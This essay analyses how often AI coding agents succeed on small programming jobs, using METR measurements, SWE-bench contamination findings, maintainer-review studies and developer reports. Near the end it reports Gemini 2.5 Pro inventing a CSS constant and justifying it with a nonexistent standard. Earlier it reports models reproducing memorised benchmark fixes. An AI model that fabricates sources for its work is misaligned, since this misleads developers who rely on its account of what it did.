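A model with a 95% success rate might fail any given task one time in twenty, apparently at random, or it might complete 95% of tasks every time and never complete the rest. Retrying a failed task usually works in the first case, where two failures in a row happen once in 400 tries, but never in the second.

METR's data look more like the second model. For example, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks that take people around two hours and never solved another third. METR now makes six attempts at each task. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of these tasks, rather than two thirds.

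Across METR's collection, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts consisted entirely of passes or entirely of failures. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts at the same task were independent and METR's curve gave the right chances of success. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which four attempts in a row all succeed half the time. That ratio would be more than five if failures were purely random and the slope were 1, and it would be one if failures were purely systematic.

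Outside METR's tasks, random failure seems to matter more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent always succeeds or always fails when it repeats the same task. The researchers ran agents five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of simulated customer service. They reworded the instructions between runs and also tested how agents coped with deliberate faults in their tools. Their announcement, *New Paper*, reports that agents often fail on repeated attempts at tasks they can solve, and that over 18 months accuracy improved substantially but reliability only modestly. Neither benchmark sorts its tasks by how long they take people, so the study cannot give a rate for four-minute jobs, but it suggests that a model that has done a job once may not do it again.

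Even a high average success rate leaves a noticeable risk for someone who delegates small jobs. Kwa says some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, particularly work where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. At 98%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 unrelated tasks is 33% (1 − 0.98^20). That chance is 71% at a 94% success rate, the figure from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve, and still 18% at 99%. Unless failures are easy to recognize, the user has to check all 20 results to find any that failed.

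These figures hold for unrelated tasks whether the failures are random or systematic. But a developer's tasks are usually related, because they often come from the same program and call for the same few kinds of change. If a model always failed at one kind of task in 50 and always succeeded at the rest, and 50 developers each gave it a different kind, one developer would see it fail every time and the other 49 would never see it fail.

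## Whose four minutes: people who know the code and people who do not

When developers complain that a model failed a five-minute job, they usually mean a job that would have taken them five minutes. Someone new to the same program might need an hour. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and says that its times probably overstate how long such work takes professionals in their daily jobs.

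Kwa and colleagues illustrate project knowledge with the example of a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer can guess at the cause from past bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organization would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. A newcomer can find the right place by reading the code, but the organization's priorities may not be written down anywhere.

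METR's main tasks require little prior knowledge of the code, so the best evidence of how much that knowledge matters is a small experiment in which contractors and maintainers worked on METR's own code.

### METR's test on its own repository

The researchers took five recent issues (written requests to fix or change a program) from an internal repository. These were real work for METR's staff. One contained two requests, so the researchers split it, making six. They recorded how long the maintainers took and had outside baseliners attempt four of the six, with one person on each. Three models from 2024 attempted all six: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

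Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's proposed change. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if they had quibbles but could still merge it, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite. The models' figures below are therefore average grades, not success rates.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time and grade | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
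|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crash in a plotting step) | 5 min | 81 min, 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 9, second request | 5 min | 69 min, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 (comments in ten files) | 5 min | 93 min, 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 (reweighting in a statistical procedure) | 20 min | 113 min, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first request | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baseliners' slowdown ranged from 5-fold on issue 8 to 18-fold on issue 11. (The 69 minutes are for a slightly different version of the request.) On issue 8, the baseliner spent nearly two hours and still produced something the maintainers could not merge. The issue's whole description was a title and one sentence saying that the procedure "does not reweight runs".

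### The three five-minute issues

Three of the six issues took a maintainer five minutes and are the closest match in METR's data to the small jobs that developers complain about. On these three, o1's average grades were 0.875, 0.85 and 0, for a mean of about 0.58.

Issue 1 was little more than an error message. A stage in a data pipeline had crashed because it could not find the path of a plot it was supposed to produce. The message included the stage, the path and the command, which was most of what a programmer would need. Kwa and colleagues say that models could consistently add a missing folder-creation step to one stage of a pipeline, which is presumably this fix. o1 averaged 0.875 over six attempts. Because only four grades were available, this means that maintainers could have merged at least five of the six. o1 also averaged 0.85 over five attempts at the second request in issue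 9, so maintainers could have merged at least four of those.

Issue 11, the easiest for the maintainers, asked for simple comments in ten Python files. None of the three models completed it in about 30 attempts. The models apparently misunderstood the request, rather than making small mistakes in carrying it out. If a model had understood it and made a mistake in one of the ten files, a maintainer would probably have asked for a minor change and graded the attempt 0.25. GPT-4o's average implies one such grade, and every other attempt got 0.

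METR's curve provides a rough check on whether maintainers' or baseliners' times better predict these results. The predictions below use each model's horizon on METR's tasks (9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1) and assume a slope of 1.

| Model | Predicted success from maintainers' times | Predicted success from baseliners' times | Average grade on the three issues |
|---|---|---|---|
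| GPT-4o | 65% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 27% | 0.48 |
| o1 | 89% | 33% | 0.58 |

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict and about as well as the baseliners' times would. That fits GPT-4o well, but the other two models scored between the two predictions, with o1 close to the middle. The two 20-minute issues support the conclusion more clearly, because the same curve predicts a 66% chance of success for o1 on a 20-minute task, and o1 scored 0 on all ten attempts at them.

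The sample is tiny, though, and a single issue can reverse the result. Without issue 11, o1's average on the five-minute issues would be 0.86, almost exactly what we would predict from the maintainers' times. All six requests also came from one repository, and the models are two years old.

Maintainers in the experiment took 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution. If a maintainer delegates a five-minute job, checks every attempt and does the job personally whenever the model fails, the average time spent is 3.5 + 5 × (1 − p) minutes, where p is the model's success rate. Delegating therefore saves time only if p is above 70%. Easier issues were generally quicker to grade, which lowers that threshold, but the time spent writing the request raises it. The threshold is much lower for a newcomer, such as a contractor, who would otherwise need an hour or more to do the job, so a model can save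 a contractor time even if it succeeds too rarely to save the maintainer any.

### Why newcomers are slow on short jobs

The ratios between baseliners' and maintainers' times vary a lot, but the differences are fairly steady. The baseliners took 64, 76 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers on the five-minute issues and 93 minutes longer on issue 8. This looks like the time a newcomer needs to learn how the project works, which is spent once and is roughly the same whether the job is small or large. It adds little to a two-day project, but it turns a five-minute fix into a task of an hour and a half.

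METR found a similar pattern in outside code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from public Python projects, such as the web framework Django, with solutions scored automatically by hidden tests. Each issue has a label estimating how long it would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave four issues labeled "under 15 minutes" to baseliners without that preparation, who took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the four minutes that METR used as the typical length for that label. Two issues labeled one to four hours took baseliners between two and three hours, within the labeled range.

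Six issues are too few to show how far the labels are off, but the models' results are also consistent with the labels understating how long short issues take a newcomer. That error would lower the measured horizons of weak models most, because their horizons depend more on short issues. Claude 3 Opus had a 50% horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but only 50 seconds by the labels on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, a stronger model, the two figures were much closer, at 39 and 51 minutes.

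Baseliners and models, however, lacked different kinds of knowledge. In METR's repository, baseliners often got stuck on the tools and techniques. They asked what DVC was (a program for managing data and pipelines) or needed a reminder of what bootstrapping meant. The models knew these things but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. This could explain why o1 did so well on issue 1, which took a baseliner 81 minutes, and so badly on issue 11, which took a baseliner 93. Neither a baseliner's time nor a maintainer's is a good measure of how hard a small job is for a model, because the baseliner has to learn things the model already knows, and the maintainer already knows things the model doesn't.

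### What recent scores on SWE-bench Verified can show

SWE-bench Verified has hundreds of real issues with time labels, but its scores are hard to use for judging newer models on short jobs. The best overall score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop reporting it. OpenAI does not break the score down by time label, and it found two faults in the benchmark that would make a success rate for the issues labeled under 15 minutes hard to interpret.

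Some of the tests reject correct work. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 issues that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of these issues (59.4%), which make up 16% of the whole set. In one, the tests require a function with a particular name that the description never mentions. In another, the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

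The other fault is contamination, which means that the issues and their solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of the descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one Django issue, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1, and decided to add it.

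This is a leak in the benchmark, but it also shows how knowing a project helps. A Django maintainer might have added the same setting for the same reason. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on issues they saw in training, because they have information that the description leaves out. A model has no such knowledge of a company's private code, so its success on famous public projects probably overstates how well it would do on small jobs elsewhere.

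### Failures that project knowledge does not explain

A lack of project knowledge can explain a failure only if the task depended on information that wasn't in the request. It cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's self-contained tasks that take people under 15 minutes, or why a short function returns the wrong answer when the developer stated its inputs and outputs.

The explanation also cannot account for the Hacker News commenter's figure of less than 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. These give a predicted success rate of about 94% on a five-minute task and about 72% on a task of 81 minutes, the baseliner's time for issue 1. Counting a newcomer's minutes instead of a maintainer's therefore raises the predicted failure rate from about 6% to 28%. That difference would be large in daily use, and it is enough to make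 "almost 100%" wrong for a maintainer's small jobs. But the predicted success rate would fall to 50% only if a newcomer needed more than five hours for the maintainer's five-minute job. Some old and badly documented programs may be that hard to learn, though the baseliners in METR's repository needed about an hour and a half.

Human effort, whoever does the work, also seems to be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for models. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork, with the prices clients paid. A job's price should roughly follow the hours it takes. Yet in his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says that OpenAI, which built the benchmark, found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and that he still doesn't know why. Prices also depend on urgency and bargaining, so this is weaker evidence than timed work would be. Still,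 if hours were a good measure of difficulty for models, there should have been some correlation between price and success.

Kwa and colleagues found a clearer case by accident. In one of their tasks, the model has to search a set of folders and answer a question about "the AR report". The researchers made a messier version, with meaningless file names and a request that no longer named the report. People took 53 minutes on this version instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the report was called "ARA report", and guessed. The vaguer request led it to search more widely.

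The folders contained everything o1 needed, so that failure had little to do with deep knowledge of the project. A person who found no "AR report" would probably have looked around before answering. The same mistake could happen in any small job, however well the person assigning it describes the project.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

If models lack project knowledge, giving it to them should help. Developers now routinely do this with a file of notes, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads before it starts. The notes usually describe how the code is organized, how to run the tests and what conventions to follow.

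In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written their own notes. Four agents attempted each task without notes, with the developers' notes, and with model-generated notes. The developers' notes raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated notes lowered it by 2 points, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The generated notes also raised the cost of running the agents by 23%.

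The agents did follow the notes, using a particular tool far more often when a file mentioned it. But they could have found most of the information in the notes themselves, and overviews of the code did not help them reach the relevant files any sooner, probably because agents can already search a project quickly.

The study could not have found much benefit from knowledge missing from the requests. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, and some were blank, so the researchers had a model rewrite them as detailed specifications, using the finished solution as a guide. This made the test fair, but it also added much of what a maintainer would have known. The tasks were also larger than a quick fix, averaging 119 edited lines.

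Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, kept developers' own descriptions of their changes and used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The notes again made no measurable difference. Claude succeeded on 53% of attempts without notes and 56% with them, and GPT-5.5 on 59% without and 57% with. In a third arrangement, the agents could consult reference pages, which for two of the three projects held 10 to 18 times as many words as the notes. These didn't help either, so the amount of material was probably not the problem.

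With only 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. Khatri also excluded trivial changes, so the results don't directly measure performance on jobs of a few minutes. The near misses are more informative. Khatri looked at attempts that failed only one to four tests and found none that failed because the agent lacked a fact about the project. One agent, for example, built an entire optimization but introduced a bug.

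In a more debatable case, the agent was asked to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. But maintainers would know which design their project needs, and if the request didn't make that clear, the agent lacked knowledge as well as skill. The project's notes didn't include this information. Notes written for a particular job, stating a fact the agent could not work out, might do better, but Khatri leaves that question open.

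Notes did seem to save time in one project, where they warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the warning, compared with 3.7 without it, and the attempts took about a quarter less time. Khatri found this only after looking for it, in a handful of tasks, but it makes sense because an agent can't learn from the code that it should avoid running the full set.

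People can also supply the knowledge while the agent works. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Its staff also say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams that used to hold help sessions for researchers have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Because those systems are private, this suggests that agents can now learn a good deal about an unfamiliar project, though OpenAI has unusual access to both the models and the code.

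Success on OpenAI's in-house tasks has also risen. For tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates a rise from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Stronger models probably explain much of this, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's caution that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. People who work with agents every day could be learning which jobs need little explanation and doing the others themselves.

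## Passing an automatic check and doing the job asked

Work that passes METR's automatic scoring can still fail by two stricter standards. A reviewer, often someone who will have to maintain the code, may decide it isn't good enough to keep, or the person who asked for the change may find that it doesn't do what they meant.

Suppose someone at a small company asks an agent to "sort the customer list by name". The agent writes a new 40-line sorting routine that orders customers by first name. The test uses three made-up customers, Adam Abbott, Beth Brown and Carl Cole, who come out in the same order by first name or surname, so the code passes. A reviewer would send it back because the program already has a sorting function and nobody wants to maintain two. If the agent had used the existing function, still sorting by first name, the reviewer might have accepted the change, but the sales staff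 look customers up by surname and still wouldn't have the list they wanted.

### Working code that was not fit to merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test results with human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours, so none was a task of only a few minutes.

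The agent passed the maintainers' own tests, which it could not see, on 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault they checked for.

Only four of the 15 solutions passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two were verbose, brittle or otherwise hard to maintain. One got the core function wrong even though it had passed. The 11 solutions that failed the tests had these faults about as often, apart from errors in the core function.

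METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution fit to merge, and 26 minutes for those that passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole job. The estimates are rough, because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the maintainer's. The shortest estimate was 15 minutes. A repair that long would remove the benefit of delegating a five-minute job, though a smaller change would presumably need less repair.

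Four solutions is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the agent was basic. Still, the 38% is roughly what one would expect from METR's other tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the length of these tasks. Writing working code for these issues was therefore not unusually hard, and the agent fell short mainly on things that tests don't check.

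### Maintainers' verdicts on small changes

A larger study seven months later used tasks much closer to small jobs. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a program. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI. The pull requests covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Human solutions to these issues changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

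METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

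The reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not solving the problem at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR also worked out 50% horizons from the two kinds of verdict, using the benchmark's time labels, which assume some familiarity with the code.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
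|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR warns that these horizons are less stable than its usual ones because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths. The maintainers' column is probably the more reliable of the two, since METR's method treats the many issues labeled "under 15 minutes" as four-minute tasks, and the curve needs little extrapolation near that length. On this reading, maintainers would merge about half of Claude Opus 4's solutions to the smallest issues, less than half of GPT-5's and more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

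This evidence from METR is the best support for the Hacker News commenter's 50%. It does not refute the March 2025 sentence on its own terms, because METR used automatic scoring and measured how long tasks take newcomers. Newcomers took about half an hour on issues with that label. But the maintainers' column matters more to a developer who knows the code and wants to keep the result.

The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human changes, so half is not as bad as it sounds. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. But not all the rejections were over minor faults. Even when METR counted every solution that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the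 models' scores were about half their test scores. Contamination can't explain the gap either, because a model that had memorized the original fix should be more likely to satisfy the maintainers.

### How far to trust the reviewers

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-made patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 62% of the patches. The developers did not maintain the projects, which probably made agreement harder. In the experiment on METR's own repository, Kwa and colleagues found correlations of 88% to 91% between different maintainers' grades, but only 50% to 60% between contractors' grades.

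Some reviewers also hold AI-written code to a higher standard. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if an AI had written it, even when it had passed the automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing its behavior, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. The difference was smaller for routine test additions, at 81 to 39. METR's maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change, so this attitude can't account for much of the gap METR found, although they may have guessed from the style.

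Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. METR checked 27 issues on which a model had failed the tests and found only one where the maintainers would have accepted the code. OpenAI's earlier audit found many more unfair tests, but it looked only at issues that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests would be more common.

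Passing a test is the weakest evidence that code is correct when a program has searched for anything that passes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes 1,988 patches from PraPR, an older repair tool. All of them passed the available tests, but only 83 were correct. METR's agents could not see the final tests, so passing them is much stronger evidence that the agents' code is correct.

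### Newer models and stricter grading

The newest model in METR's review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, refitted METR's merge rates and found that a flat line predicted them slightly better than a gently rising one. The post concluded that models had not improved at programming in over a year. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because it covers only five models, one of them unusually weak on code quality, and METR itself considers its merge trend shaky.

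Later benchmarks are designed to grade work by a reviewer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a solution with any of those faults scores zero. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

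Those figures imply a score of about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, if the same settings gave the best result on each set. This is partly circular, since the easiest tasks may simply be the ones that models do well on. But it does suggest that a model can often satisfy maintainers when the job suits it. (According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition has since moved to a version 2.0.)

A developer would probably expect an agent to succeed at one FrontierCode task, which is to write a helper function for warnings and use it everywhere the program prints one. For warnings that run over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so a test of behavior would pass. But the change only partly does what was asked, and the maintainer counts that as a reason to refuse it. If someone later changed where the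 helper sends its text, only the first line of these warnings would move.

On Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI's benchmark of long tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed the behavior tests on 62.1% of tasks. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that its score fell to 34.7% when the grading also covered code quality. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 34.7%. Each model passed 33 tasks, but all three passed only 13 of the same tasks. So in July 2026, at least on long tasks, code that worked was often still not acceptable.

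Two AI models judge the quality of the code on that benchmark, but an AI reviewer can evidently find a fault without judging how much it matters as a maintainer would. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. Haiku, the smallest model, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect before accepting the patch. The models also rejected correct patches 27 times, but in 18 of those cases they had pointed to a real defect that the official fix shared.

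### Brief requests

Of the three standards, whether the person gets what they meant is the hardest to test, because the tester has to know what they meant. Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by spelling out what the person wants. For example, one stdlib-js issue in METR's August study was a request for a function to slice text without cutting emoji in half. It included the function's name, its three arguments, a description of how it should differ from JavaScript's built-in version, and a link to a related module.

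Real requests are rarely so complete. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared what people typed to coding agents with the issues in two SWE-bench collections. Requests that only described a problem, with little or no context, made up 88% of the real prompts and 7% of the benchmark issues. The models did substantially better when a request also stated the desired behavior and the reason for it. In the customer list example, adding "so that sales can find people by surname" would have been enough.

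Current models still have trouble working out what a request leaves unsaid, and *SWE-RPG* (2026) suggests this is a key area for improvement. It scores agents separately on clarifying a request, planning and writing the code. Across three agents and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the average success rate was 31.5%. The 163 tasks are bug fixes and new features in existing projects and weren't selected for being short, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents succeed at small jobs.

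An AI can fail even a very simple task by misreading it. When asked to find the tallest building in 1972, GPT-4o searched only among buildings completed that year. Its code carried out that search correctly. METR's scoring program caught the mistake by checking the result against a stored correct answer, but a user who didn't know the answer couldn't have made that check. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and o1-preview got the task right four months later, so this example doesn't show how often small tasks go wrong today.

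Older models also tended not to check. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 of o1's failed attempts by cause and attributed half to giving up too early, often by submitting an answer before looking at all the relevant files. In another task, METR told the agents where to find a manual for a programming interface, but they typically guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after an error. A vague request often produces no error that would prompt them to check.

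### What METR's messiness score covers

METR devised a messiness score to estimate how far its tasks fall short of real work. Two contractors and a researcher rated each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features, such as a changing environment, mistakes that cannot be undone, or having no way to check an answer. Each feature present adds one point, so scores can range from 0 to 16. The mean was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

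Kwa and colleagues then took each task's actual success rate and subtracted the rate predicted from its length. This difference fell by about 8 percentage points with each extra feature, so a task with three more features than another of equal length would have a success rate about 24 points lower.

If each extra feature lowers the success rate by 8 points, three of them would take a four-minute task from 94% to 70%. This is only a guess, because the 8 points are an average over mostly longer tasks, where success rates have more room to fall, and very few short tasks had a high score. METR did not rate the SWAA questions. Its list also has no feature for ambiguous everyday phrases. It covers unstated scoring rules and judgment calls about what would be useful, but the building question would probably get no point for its wording. METR has therefore hardly tested requests that are both brief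 and vague.

Kwa and colleagues found that models improved as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 points in both the messier and the tidier half between January 2023 and May 2025. This matters for forecasts, but it doesn't answer a developer whose complaint is that an agent fails today. Kwa and colleagues also concede that they chose the messiness features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the 8-point penalty may overstate the effect of messiness in general. That is a good reason not to apply the penalty to models released long after the study.

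### "Against the METR graph"

Witkin, whose essay appeared in the AI publication Transformer, gives messiness more weight than METR does. No model in METR's data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result, because METR says that messiness captures some of the difference between its tasks and hard real-world ones.

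METR accepts the premise, but the conclusion is too strong. The messier tasks also tended to be longer, so their low success rate partly reflects their length. Some real jobs, such as correcting a label on a web page, also have almost none of the 16 messiness features. The 30% figure is very weak evidence about jobs that take a few minutes.

Witkin's next objection is contamination. METR acknowledges that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the study and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten were public but had no public solutions. This could well have raised the measured success rates, so it counts against the figure of "almost 100%". But on the shortest tasks, memory is partly a real skill. A model that already knows a fact from Wikipedia doesn't need to look it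 up, which helps a user as much as it helps a test score.

Witkin's essay criticizes the human timings most harshly. METR paid the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Witkin argues that most people therefore earned more by working slowly. METR accepts that its times are probably too long, but Kwa and colleagues also describe factors that shortened them. The pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task, and METR counted only successful attempts.

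Witkin is probably right that METR's human times for short tasks are inflated, since baseliners spent so much of their time reading instructions. Inflated times wouldn't change how often the models succeeded, but they would mean that a task METR lists at four minutes is a smaller job than that figure suggests.

Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in those times. This is true of the intervals around each horizon, but METR did add random errors to the times when it tested its forecast. ErnestScribbler's rerun also allowed for these errors, and the growth rate was almost unchanged.

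Witkin concludes that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's benchmark. One reader replied that the graph clearly contains some signal, and that critics should predict where it will fail to carry over to other work. That approach is better, and METR's review by maintainers is an example of it, because it measured how often work that passed the tests also met a stricter standard. Another reader argued that the exact values hardly matter as long as growth is exponential. That may be true for forecasting, but a steady growth rate is compatible with almost any success rate on four-minute jobs.

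## What developers report and what reports can show

People who use agents at work see problems that benchmarks leave out. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals can change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Aperocky, a commenter in the Hacker News thread, said that after a few rounds of agent-written changes, a program's design stops making sense as a whole and the developer has to throw much of the work away. A test that gives the agent a fresh copy of the program for each task cannot measure how well it handles a small request in code it has already changed several times.

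In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that agents rarely do as well in real-world scenarios as on benchmarks, and that it therefore treats benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds. So a developer's complaint can be right even when it contradicts a test score. But users rarely count their successes and failures, and in METR's experiment developers were wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

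### Accounts of success and failure

The Hacker News thread that contains the "not even 50%" complaint opens with a success. In a prompt about as long as a tweet, a commenter called subdavis asked Anthropic's Opus, presumably the then-new Opus 4.5, to "Add vector search" to a hobby project. (Vector search finds text by meaning rather than by exact words.) The agent installed a search engine, fetched a model to convert text into numbers, wrote a tool to move the old index over, and built the user interface. It finished in 15 minutes, and the result worked the first time. The commenter, who knew very little about the subject, estimated that the job would have taken over four hours by hand.

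Opus 4.5's horizons on METR's tests imply a success rate of about 55% on four-hour tasks, so neither success nor failure would have been surprising. The story still counts somewhat against the complaint, because an agent that failed at half of all four-minute steps, and could not repair them, would almost never finish a job like this one. But the agent was free to choose the search engine, the model and the layout, and many different results would have pleased the commenter, whereas a request to correct one label in an existing program has only one right answer.

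The programmer Simon Willison wrote in the thread that he had OpenAI's Codex translate a program that reads web pages, originally written in Python, into JavaScript. Codex ran for more than four hours, checking its work against 9,200 tests. On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an "inflection point", after which many much harder coding problems came within reach. That judgment concerns hard problems, though, and the translation job had an unusually thorough set of tests to catch mistakes.

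Other commenters were less enthusiastic. One who had spent many hours making routines run faster found most models underwhelming at it and thought Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the best at the trickiest parts. Another, twotwotwo, called Anthropic's cheap Haiku 4.5 "subjectively decent" at small edits with its reasoning switched on, which was the thread's only other first-hand verdict on such edits. Neither reported how often the models succeeded.

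The fullest account of small failures comes from Domenic, the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of over a million lines that reproduces most of a web browser in JavaScript. Between 15 March and 20 April 2025, Domenic completed 19 work items for a METR experiment, nine of them with AI allowed. For those nine, Domenic mostly used the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or what was probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR published its claim of near-perfect success on short tasks during those same weeks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its best model, so the account can be used to check that claim against models from the same period.

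Agents got stuck in loops while fixing linter errors (code style problems flagged by an automated checker) and while putting file names in alphabetical order. They could not find a relevant file in a reasonable time. When writing tests, they ignored the conventions in dozens of neighboring files, and they kept failing to save their work with Git, the standard tool for recording changes. With a carefully refined prompt, they sometimes produced three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, then made bizarre mistakes again.

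Several of these tasks would take anyone who works with code a minute or two, and sorting file names requires no special knowledge of jsdom. These failures are good evidence that the success rate on small tasks in that project in spring 2025 was not "almost 100%". They don't show that the rate was below 50%, because Domenic reports the kinds of failure but not how often each occurred.

In one of the failures, Domenic asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to implement a newer feature of CSS, the language that describes how web pages look. Older features of that kind each have a numbered constant, but newer ones do not. Gemini still added one, with an invented value of 16, and justified it by citing a combined standard that does not exist. Domenic thinks the models had learned old versions of web specifications and were writing from memory instead of reading the current text.

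### The trial in which developers misjudged their speed

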